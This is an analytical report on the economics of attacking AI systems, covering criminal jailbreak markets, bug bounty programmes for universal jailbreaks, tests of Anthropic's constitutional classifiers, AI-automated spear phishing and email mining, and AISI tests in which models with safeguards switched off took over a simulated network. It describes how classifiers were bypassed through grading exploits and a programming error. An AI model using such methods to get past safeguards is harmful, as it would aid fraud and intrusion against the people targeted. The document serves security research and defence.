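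Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed more than 160 conversations about AI on cybercrime forums over seven months and found that criminals were increasingly curious about what it could do for them. According to the security company ReliaQuest, jailbreaks for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT still circulate on such forums because criminals want the better output of leading models. But a jailbreak's circulation is weak evidence that it works. Sophos' *AI in the underground* notes that many claims criminals make about AI are unconfirmed and that some of their peers remain sceptical.

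### Paying for a model that doesn't refuse

People who don't want to search forums can buy access to a model that supposedly refuses nothing. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes one such service, Luciferus, which Sophos found advertised in August. The advertised price was $35 to $75 a month, while the price on the service's own website was $22 to $47. Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* gives prices of 60 to 100 euros a month for similar products and about 5,000 euros for a private version.

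The sellers of Luciferus said they had built their own model. Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. Sophos researchers asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a program that controls someone else's computer remotely, and received source code, which they did not run.

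Other services also turned out to use existing models. The Record reports that researchers examined products sold as "WormGPT" in 2025 and found adapted versions of existing models. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a service whose sellers denied relying on a jailbreak. A customer may therefore pay for a jailbreak of a commercial model without knowing it, and lose the service when the model's developer blocks the jailbreak.

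A downloaded model without safeguards has no such weakness. Its developer can't correct copies that other people run, and there is no account to suspend. The customer gives up some quality, since the best downloadable models are behind the leading commercial ones. A service like Luciferus can sell scam letters without having to get past a deployed agent's safeguards, but anyone who wants to read an executive's mail still has to attack her assistant.

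An attacker who sells the use of a jailbreak instead of posting it can give customers the model's answers without revealing how to get them. The seller does the persistent work, so the customers can be as unskilled as any member of a crowd. The seller has good reason to keep the method secret from competitors and from the AI company, which could block it. One secret method could then serve hundreds of customers, and a company watching public forums would find the advertisement but not the method.

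### Ten thousand users for a day or one group for 140 days

An attack's *exposure* is the number of people who use it multiplied by the number of days they use it. If the number of users changes from day to day, exposure is the sum of the daily counts.

In an invented example, someone posts a jailbreak for the email assistant on a popular forum. The next day, 10,000 people use it, and the company blocks it that evening. One criminal group keeps a second jailbreak to itself and uses it for 140 days before the company notices.

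Most of the 10,000 people only want to see whether the jailbreak works. Suppose 100 of them (1%) use it to write scam letters, and each causes $200 of losses. The criminal group works on scams full time and causes $1,000 of losses a day.

| | Public jailbreak | Private jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 people | 1 group |
| Days of use | 1 | 140 |
| Exposure (user-days) | 10,000 | 140 |
| Average harm per user-day | $2 | $1,000 |
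| Total harm | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Most harm by any one user | $200 | $140,000 |

The public jailbreak has about 71 times the exposure of the private one, but the private one does seven times as much harm. The group would cause more total harm than the crowd as long as it caused more than $143 of losses a day. A company that ranked the two jailbreaks by how often its customers used them would deal with the less harmful one first.

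The result depends heavily on how quickly the company blocks the public jailbreak. If that took a week and 10,000 people used the jailbreak every day, exposure would rise to 70,000 user-days and the harm to $140,000, the same as for the private one. A week's delay is plausible, since Shen and colleagues found five jailbreaks that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days.

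Exposure also counts every user-day equally, regardless of how much the user does that day. A hobbyist may try a jailbreak twice in a day, while a group with a simple program could use it thousands of times. One case can also follow the other, if a member of the group posts the jailbreak on day 140 or somebody else discovers it independently. The harm is then $160,000, though publication also finally leads the company to block the jailbreak.

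### Does publishing a jailbreak help defenders?

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker before telling the public. In a document on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that such reports help defenders more than attackers, and quotes the US government's opinion that responsible disclosure is nearly always in the national interest. Both views concern software flaws, and a jailbreak may be harder to fix. Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks exploit a basic capability of the model and would take a long time to patch.

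The best argument for publishing is that defenders read what attackers post. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, and they can't find an attack that nobody mentions there. The November 2023 tests fit this argument. Widely shared jailbreaks lost slightly more of their effect than obscure ones, and all three prompts that still worked well were obscure. Private reports may also go unanswered. Shen and colleagues disclosed their findings to five organisations, and only one acknowledged them before they submitted their paper.

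Attackers read the same posts, though, and may act on them sooner. On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5's release, a user of a criminal forum said he had bypassed the model's system prompt. ZeroFox, the security company that found this post, also saw a user of another forum ask whether anyone had tested the jailbreak. Criminals were therefore looking for a working attack within about a day, though neither message proves that they had one. Defenders can take much longer to act, as with the jailbreak that stayed online for 240 days.

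Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for everyone. Hall blames a jailbreak that a well-known researcher, Pliny the Liberator, had published a few days earlier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers. Poireault's account has better support, because Anthropic confirmed reviewing the Amazon report.

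The danger may have been small, since according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the demonstration the company reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. The classifier blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A report to the authorities can evidently lead to a fix in under three weeks without a public forum, at least when a government has taken the product off the market.

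The invented figures for the email assistant help illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that publishing a jailbreak causes $20,000 of harm before the company blocks it, but also ends any secret use that would have caused $140,000. If publishing is the only way to get the jailbreak blocked, it reduces expected harm when there is more than a one-in-seven chance that somebody is already using the jailbreak secretly. If a private report would get it blocked just as quickly, publishing first only adds $20,000 of harm. The case for publishing is therefore strongest when the developer ignores private reports, or when other developers and their customers need to know about a weakness that their products share.

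It is very hard to estimate the chance that someone else already has the jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity deals with part of this. It adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the full score for how easily it can be obtained, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

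That is a sensible way to judge the threat from a crowd, which can use only what it can easily find. But a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to discover can also get zero, even though a persistent adversary may be able to do that work. Assessors can raise the final rating if they think the scores understate the risk, but they would do so for this reason only if they suspected that an adversary had found the same jailbreak before the trusted reporter did.

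## What do bounty programmes find, and whom do they represent?

A *bounty programme* is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report a weakness, so that the company hears about it before criminals use it. Software companies have run them since the 1990s, so researchers have a long record of how much of what they find comes from large numbers of people and how much from a persistent few. AI companies have copied the idea, and some publish how many hours people spent attacking their systems.

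### How a bounty works

The company first sets the programme's scope, which defines what it will pay for. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty that covers attacks that hijack its agents. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI runs separate private programmes for some of the most dangerous jailbreaks.

A finder then has to prove the weakness is real. OpenAI requires a hijack to work at least half the time, and Anthropic pays nothing for a report on its systems' security if it lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. These rules screen out false claims. In June 2026, according to Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined a researcher's supposed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The company found that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

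The 50% rule also excludes attacks that would be useful to someone targeting many users. A message that hijacks one assistant in 20 would earn no bounty, but an attacker who sent it to all 100,000 users of the email assistant could hijack 5,000 users' assistants.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google sets rewards and sorts reports. A public table gives the maximum reward for each type and severity of flaw, and reviewers adjust the amount for factors such as the report's quality. Google's engineers merge reports with the same underlying cause. Most reports don't lead them to a flaw.

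Sorting reports costs money, so a larger crowd isn't always better for the company. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical paper, finds that extra participants can make a bounty less attractive to the company running it. By October 2026 Google had frozen its bounty for open-source software, and Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, links this to a large number of poor reports written with AI.

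The last element is disclosure, the rules on what a finder may tell others. Some companies let finders publish once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI's bounties for biological misuse require a non-disclosure agreement that covers every prompt, answer and finding.

### Many finders with one find each

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190. The programmes accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Reward recipients most commonly received only one bounty.

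One Google employee came close to matching the crowd of bounty hunters in the number of flaws found. SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports that Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive internal researcher found 263 flaws. That researcher was exceptional and salaried, but a persistent adversary might be too. The crowd was still good value, since each programme the article covers cost about as much as one member of a browser security team.

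Some outsiders are very productive. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) found that most participants in several programmes sold one or two flaws. But in its data from HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms, the top 1% were six people who earned 161 bounties between them. At Facebook, the top seven people earned 274.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, measured how finds depend on numbers and on effort in 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of flaws found, B, grows slightly faster than the number of researchers, h:

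B ∝ h^1.10

A programme with twice as many researchers therefore has about 2.14 times as many finds. This doesn't prove that doubling a programme's researchers would multiply its finds by 2.14, because a programme with many easy flaws may attract more researchers.

A researcher's expected payoff from a single programme falls with each further find. The frequency of a researcher's k-th find is proportional to k^−1.85, so tenth finds are only about 1.4% as common as first ones. Total earnings grow as k^1.40, because later finds tend to pay better. Multiplying frequency by total earnings gives an expected payoff proportional to k^−0.45, which at the tenth find is about a third of its value at the first.

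Researchers do better by moving on to other programmes. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rises slightly with each find, and older programmes receive fewer reports in months when new ones open. Finds in a typical programme decline with its age, t, roughly as t^−0.4, so the 32nd week brings about a quarter as many as the first. Maillart and colleagues think that each person brings particular skills and habits, finds the flaws these can reveal, and then struggles to find more. They advise companies to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well.

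HackerOne gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends keeping experienced people because, in its own data, the average payout rises as someone finds more flaws in the same programme. Both results can be true, since later finds may be rarer but more serious. The people who reach a tenth find were probably also better than average from the start.

This is weak evidence that a persistent adversary would run out of ideas. Maillart and colleagues had no data on hours worked, so they couldn't distinguish a researcher who left for a better-paying programme from one who was stuck. A group that wants one executive's files can't get them from another target, and if its members get stuck, it can hire someone with different skills.

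### Do bounty hunters find what attackers use?

How much a company should worry about a secret jailbreak depends partly on the chance that someone else will find it too. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, estimated this chance for browser flaws from more than 31,000 reports on Firefox and Chromium, the software underlying Chrome. A second person independently reported about 9% of the flaws in released versions. The true rate of rediscovery must be higher, because criminals and spies who find a flaw don't report it.

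Many of the second reports came within days of the first. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited number of flaws are quick to find, while others can stay hidden for a long time. A crowd is likely to find the easy flaws but may leave many others for a patient attacker.

They also compared reported flaws with 55 that attackers had exploited. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws had the highest severity rating, compared with 25.8% of those that outsiders reported. Outsiders rarely reported flaws in the Firefox component that attackers exploited most often. The sample is small and includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

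The size of rewards affects which flaws people look for. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled its rewards for the most serious flaws in its main programme. Wang and colleagues found that the number of high-value flaws reported then rose. Some came from veterans who had redirected their effort and others from skilled newcomers. The earlier number was therefore lower partly because Google paid less. Other large programmes did not raise their rewards in this period, so some of the extra effort may have been diverted from them.

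### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented AI bounty tested classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's messages and another checks the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bounty received 800 applications and that 405 people were invited to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with these safeguards. It counts 183 participants as active, meaning that each sent at least 15 queries and was blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

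Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, defined here as one method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half the average for a model without safeguards. Rewards ran up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the participant got answered.

Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best single report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

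Participants had some help that a real attacker would lack, including a description of the defence and feedback on which answers had passed. But they faced an unusually strict system, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and would have been useless as a product. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to contain the right terms.

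One report appeared to contain answers to every question, but it exploited a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, because the classifier had worked, but the answers would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar test to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats with the system. The same number of people passed the first level, so the count apparently leaves out everyone who failed it.

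Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, which needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two used methods that were not universal under the contest's rules. The four received $55,000 in total.

The numbers are too small to conclude that the public did better than the invited experts or that the second system was weaker. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours in both tests, there would be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

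Under the same assumption, the first test rules out little. Its 4,720 hours without a find are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as one find per 1,600 hours, and ten people could work 1,600 hours in a month.

### What counts as universal?

Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 for an invitation-only programme in May 2025. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a weakness that lets people consistently bypass the safeguards across many topics. When the programme ended, participants moved to a new one for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons found on public forums.

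OpenAI's definition is narrower. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for an agent in ChatGPT, required a single prompt that got the agent to answer all ten questions from a new chat. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the prompt not trigger moderation, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

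| Programme | What a finder had to show | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first bounty | One method, ten questions, at least half the usual detail | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, public challenge (February 2025) | One method, eight questions, detailed answers | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (May 2025) | Consistent success across many topics | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | One prompt, ten questions | $25,000 |
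| OpenAI, GPT-5 (September 2025) | One prompt, ten questions, no moderation triggered | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | One prompt, five questions, no moderation triggered | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's set challenge | $50,000 |

A universal jailbreak, a single prompt that works on everything, is ideal for a crowd, but a persistent adversary doesn't need one. Someone who needs ten answers can use ten prompts and spend a week on each. OpenAI's first two programmes offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all the questions with several prompts, less than half the prize for a universal jailbreak, although the two results are worth the same to a persistent adversary. The rule about moderation fits this attacker better, since a flagged account may be shut down before the attacker has finished.

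Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that partial success is of little use to an attacker. If a jailbreak has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each step of a ten-step process, it has about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. The model is reasonable for an attacker who tries one jailbreak and gives up, but it underestimates the risk from someone who keeps the six or so answers the first jailbreak yields and looks for another way to get the rest.

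A jailbreak can also meet the definition and still be of limited use, because an attacker who gets past the safeguard may receive bad advice. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks reduced a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%.

Attackers made 198,000 attempts against the newer classifiers over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk weakness but no universal jailbreak. This is a good result for that many attempts, but it rules out less because it covers fewer hours than the first bounty. Finding none in 1,700 hours is still compatible with a rate of one universal jailbreak every 570 hours.

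### Whom do the participants stand in for?

Participants in these programmes are a good substitute for a skilled crowd. Most of the people Sharma and colleagues invited had attacked AI models before, and some hunted bounties full time. They worked separately, used many methods and spent about 26 hours on average. A typical hobbyist on a forum probably has less skill and spends less time, so a defence that survives the bounty will probably survive most hobbyists too.

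Bounty participants are a poorer substitute for criminals. Anthropic used an AI model to grade applicants' answers to questions for effort, skill and ethics, and invited those with high scores. This deliberately excluded some of the people whose behaviour the test was meant to predict. Participants also had to respect legal limits. For example, OpenAI's agent bounty requires some tests to comply with other companies' terms of service, which a fraudster would ignore.

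Bounty participants and potential attackers overlap. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a bounty as a way to divert some people who might otherwise attack. If that happens, the bounty reduces the number of attackers as well as revealing flaws, but the remaining attackers are the ones the reward didn't tempt.

Money matters less to criminals in one respect, because they need the attack to produce something they can use. In the public challenge, participants learned immediately from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the answer's instructions to find out. The company could also have updated its classifiers during a real attack, but it left them unchanged during the week of the challenge.

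State groups differ most from bounty participants. A team of ten working full time for a year has about 20,000 hours, more than four times the estimated total for the first bounty. The team's hours are also more productive, because its members can build on one another's failures. The bounty's 183 participants were competing for rewards and had little reason to share an idea before it earned them a reward. A state group that found a universal jailbreak would also keep it rather than report it.

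Government testers may be a better guide to such a team. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a page by the security vendor Penligent, describes results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the Institute reported. A few hours is far less than the thousands that bounty participants spent on Anthropic's classifiers, although their task concerned biological weapons rather than cyberattacks, and the Institute may have had better access. Anthropic uses both kinds of tester. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the Institute and CAISI as well as participants recruited through HackerOne.

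### What the price of an attack reveals

An unclaimed reward is evidence of security only if enough capable people know about the offer, are allowed to take part and would rather sell a jailbreak than keep it. If those conditions hold, and OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak but receives none, then finding one presumably costs more than $50,000.

Even then, each person will put in less effort than the reward suggests. Suppose a specialist thinks she has a 10% chance of winning the $50,000. The offer is worth $5,000 to her, which pays for 50 hours at $100 an hour. At the same rate and with the same chance of success, a group that values the result at $1 million could justify 1,000 hours. The specialist might therefore give up long before an equally skilled group does, though both are behaving sensibly.

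Actual pay is even lower. Anthropic's first bounty paid an average of about $20 per hour of attack and the public challenge about $15, with most people earning nothing. Companies can get a lot of work for this price because many participants also want a reputation, a job or an interesting puzzle. An attacker may therefore not be able to hire the same people for $20 an hour.

Prices are even harder to compare between programmes, because a company sets them by the harm it fears and the number of reports it expects to pay for. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives $7,500 as the top reward in the programme that covers hijacked agents. Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised the top reward in its main bug bounty to $172,000, for exceptional critical findings. The second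 figure is 23 times the first, which doesn't necessarily mean agents are that much easier to hijack. Hijacks that are easy to find would soon become expensive at $172,000 each, whereas the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack.

A rising bounty is also ambiguous. OpenAI may have doubled its bounty for breaking biological safeguards because they had become harder to break, or because a break would now do more harm. Because of the programme's non-disclosure agreement, outsiders cannot check how many people tried or whether anyone won.

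Finifter and colleagues noted that underground buyers paid far more for vulnerabilities than browser companies paid in bounties. An honest finder accepts less in return for a legal sale and public credit. Bounty prices therefore give some idea of what it costs to buy an attack from an honest specialist, but they are a poor guide to what a state would pay.

### Paying for the first break

Many programmes pay only the first person to report each flaw. This encourages quick reports, which is useful against a crowd that may soon find the same flaw. It also discourages people from spending months on a difficult attack, since a competitor could report it first.

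OpenAI's 2025 programmes went further by reserving the main reward for the first universal jailbreak of any kind. Once someone wins it, a participant with a completely different method can receive only a smaller award, at the company's discretion. The company may therefore not learn how many ways there are to break its defence.

In its public challenge, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and different participants won the two prizes. If the challenge had ended when someone first passed all eight levels, Anthropic would have missed the universal jailbreak, the more dangerous method. It also paid the other two successful participants, although it hadn't promised to.

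A low pass mark has a similar effect, because participants who have earned the reward have little reason to test whether their method could extract more detail. Sharma and colleagues paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, and they acknowledge that a stronger incentive might have led participants to find more powerful attacks.

One proposal, which Maillart and colleagues attribute to Ozment, is to let the reward grow until someone claims it. After time t it would be:

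R(t) = R₀ + ε × t

R₀ is the starting reward and ε is the amount added per unit of time. The increase compensates people for continuing to search once the easy flaws are gone. It also gives someone who has found a flaw a reason to delay reporting it, though anyone who waits may lose the whole reward to a competitor. Setting ε is difficult because the company doesn't know how much work the next flaw will take to find or how many people are searching.

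A company can also keep using a bounty finding after paying for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes checking the new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which stops old attacks from returning unnoticed. A group that keeps its method secret can ignore the price of a bounty, but its attack may stop working if a bounty hunter reports the same method.

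## Does cheap automation erase the difference?

Much of the difference between a persistent adversary and a member of a crowd comes from the cost of human effort. AI models can now do some of an attacker's work for less than the $15 to $20 an hour that Anthropic's bounty participants earned on average. If a program can study a target for a few cents, a fraudster with a million addresses can afford to study everyone on the list. A program that can keep attacking for a few hundred dollars would also let one person be persistent without spending weeks on it.

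### Breadth and depth together

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues argued that attackers had almost always had to choose between reaching many victims and studying one, and that language models might soon let them do both. They calculate what an attack is worth to a criminal as follows:

value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the weakness and building the exploit

An *exploit* is a working way to use a flaw to break into a system. It costs about the same whether the software has a thousand users or a million, so criminals prefer popular software. They also can't afford to study each victim, so they attack everyone the same way. Ransomware suits this approach because almost everyone wants their files back.

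Automation can lower the fixed cost of an exploit and raise the profit from each victim by finding what that victim would pay most to protect. An attack can then be profitable with fewer victims. In a hypothetical example, an exploit costs $10,000 and earns $5 per victim, so the criminal needs 2,000 victims to break even. If automation cuts the cost to $100 and doubles the profit per victim, the criminal needs only ten.

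Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could find valuable material in half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. They compared cheap models with a conventional program for finding sensitive data.

| | Conventional program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | Just over 300 | Over 600 |
| Precision (share of reported passwords that were real) | Just under 70% | Over 95% |
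| Cost of searching all the emails | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |

The model was worth its higher price if a password was worth more than 40 cents. The researchers also translated a sample of the documents into other languages. The conventional program found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, while the model did about as well as it had in English.

The researchers then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails together and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly identified one man as having an affair with a colleague, a fact that a blackmailer could use and a search for passwords would miss. Searching the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or $20 per mailbox if the total were $3,000.

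To measure the cost of finding weaknesses, Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious, for a total of $270. They thought this was still too expensive for criminals but expected prices to keep falling. One small model was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords and cost less than a hundredth as much.

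Mistakes by the model don't weaken the argument much. If 10% of attempts fail because the model hallucinated a flaw, the attacker loses about 10% of the income. Carlini and colleagues were more doubtful that models would help states and other sophisticated attackers, because human experts were still better at finding and exploiting flaws. That was a reasonable view in May 2025, but models have improved a lot since.

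### AI-written spear phishing

Researchers have measured the effect of automation most directly in *spear phishing*, phishing tailored to one recipient. In one of the earliest trials, GPT-4's emails got up to 44% of recipients to click, while emails people wrote using psychological manipulation got up to 79%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with 101 participants. A program searched for public information about each person, then wrote and sent an email. The click rate was 54% for both fully automated emails and emails by human experts, 56% for AI emails with human help, and 12% for ordinary scam emails. With only about 25 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a 20-point gap between the experts and the program. The models tested are also old now, since the results first appeared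 in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024).

A much larger trial found that people still had a clear advantage. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university. Their program ran a web search for each address, summarised the results in a profile, chose a fictitious sender and wrote the message. For 100 of the staff, a researcher did the same work by hand, with five minutes for reading and two for writing.

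| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. But most of the generic emails went to staff about whom there was no public information, and these staff clicked less often than their colleagues. Among staff with some public information about them, about 6% clicked on a generic email, so personalisation raised their click rate by a factor of about 1.7. This fairer comparison relies on only about 600 generic emails.

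Each personalised email cost less than three cents, including the web search and renting a graphics processor. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating the text alone at 0.2 to 0.4 cents.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when each method is profitable. Personalising 100 emails with AI costs about $3 and brings about four extra clicks, so it is worthwhile if a click is worth more than about 70 cents. A person who earns $20 an hour costs about $2.30 per email and gets 14 more clicks per 100 emails than the AI, so hiring one instead is worthwhile if a click is worth more than about $16. AI is therefore the best choice for frauds in which a click is worth between about 70 cents and $16. It is still far too expensive for the pharmaceutical spammers in Herley's example, who earn almost nothing per email. A group that wants one executive's files would still do well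 to write to her by hand.

Better models could change this. Czybik and colleagues used small models on their own computers to protect the staff's privacy, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small test. More information about the target may not help, though. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on personalised emails about half as often as other staff, perhaps because the models wrote vaguer messages when they had more material. The same could apply to executives, who often have long public profiles.

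The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates, but it had also set its spam filter to let the emails through. The trial measured only clicks by human readers. An attacker trying to hijack an email assistant can use the same automated research to choose a plausible sender and subject, but the click rates don't show whether the assistant would follow the email's instructions.

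### The price of persistence

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, describes a test of whether models could carry out a long attack on one well-defended target. The target was a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. A model started with access to the network but no password, and had to gain administrator control of the research department's systems without human help.

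*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports AI models' results against a test network that AISI had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, much as a persistent adversary would.

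Several of the test's conditions helped the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.
- Automated protection was running on the computers, but no person or AI was responding to the attack.
- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
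- One of Windows' security features was off, and the software lacked patches released since September.

The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. But AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic results. On its tests with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

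GPT-6.2 Astra's median run costs about $11 an hour, while a specialist might charge $100. An hour of the model's work may be worth more or less than a specialist's, but $168 is little enough for one person to pay out of curiosity. The group that wants the executive's files could also use such a model to attack her employer's network without hijacking her assistant.

AISI's test did not involve hijacking an agent, but automation could make that cheaper too. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 5,000 attempts at one of the unbroken scenarios could still have had about an 85% chance of success. If a program could make attempts as good as the participants' for a hypothetical ten cents each, all 5,000 would cost $500.

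The median cost of $168 doesn't include the effort of getting a model that will cooperate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That should discourage casual users more than a group that can search for requests among the 8.5% the model doesn't refuse.

Attackers can avoid these refusals by using downloadable models. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months. If the gap stays the same, they should match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. But AISI warns that its finding doesn't predict whether downloadable models will reproduce the larger advances closed models have made since February 2026.

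Cheaper attacks don't give anyone a new reason to attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. A hobbyist with $168 to spend still has no use for the executive's files. The people most likely to become persistent adversaries are those who already had a motive but couldn't afford the work, such as a small competitor or an angry former employee.

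Real attackers appear to be using this kind of automation. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, with greater speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses. Some of the increase may come from existing attackers adopting AI, so we can't infer the number of new attackers from it.

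### More attacks against more defences

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS), asks how many extra defences would make up for a huge increase in attacks. In his simplest model an attacker has to get past every defence in a single attempt. If each defence fails with probability q, there are m independent defences, and attackers make N independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is:

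L = 1 − (1 − qᵐ)ᴺ

This is the earlier formula for at least one success, with qᵐ as the chance that a single attempt works. Each extra defence multiplies that chance by q, so weak defences can be strong together. In Lohn's example, each defence fails 43% of the time, yet ten of them keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attempts. The defender needs only 17 more defences to keep it there against five million attempts.

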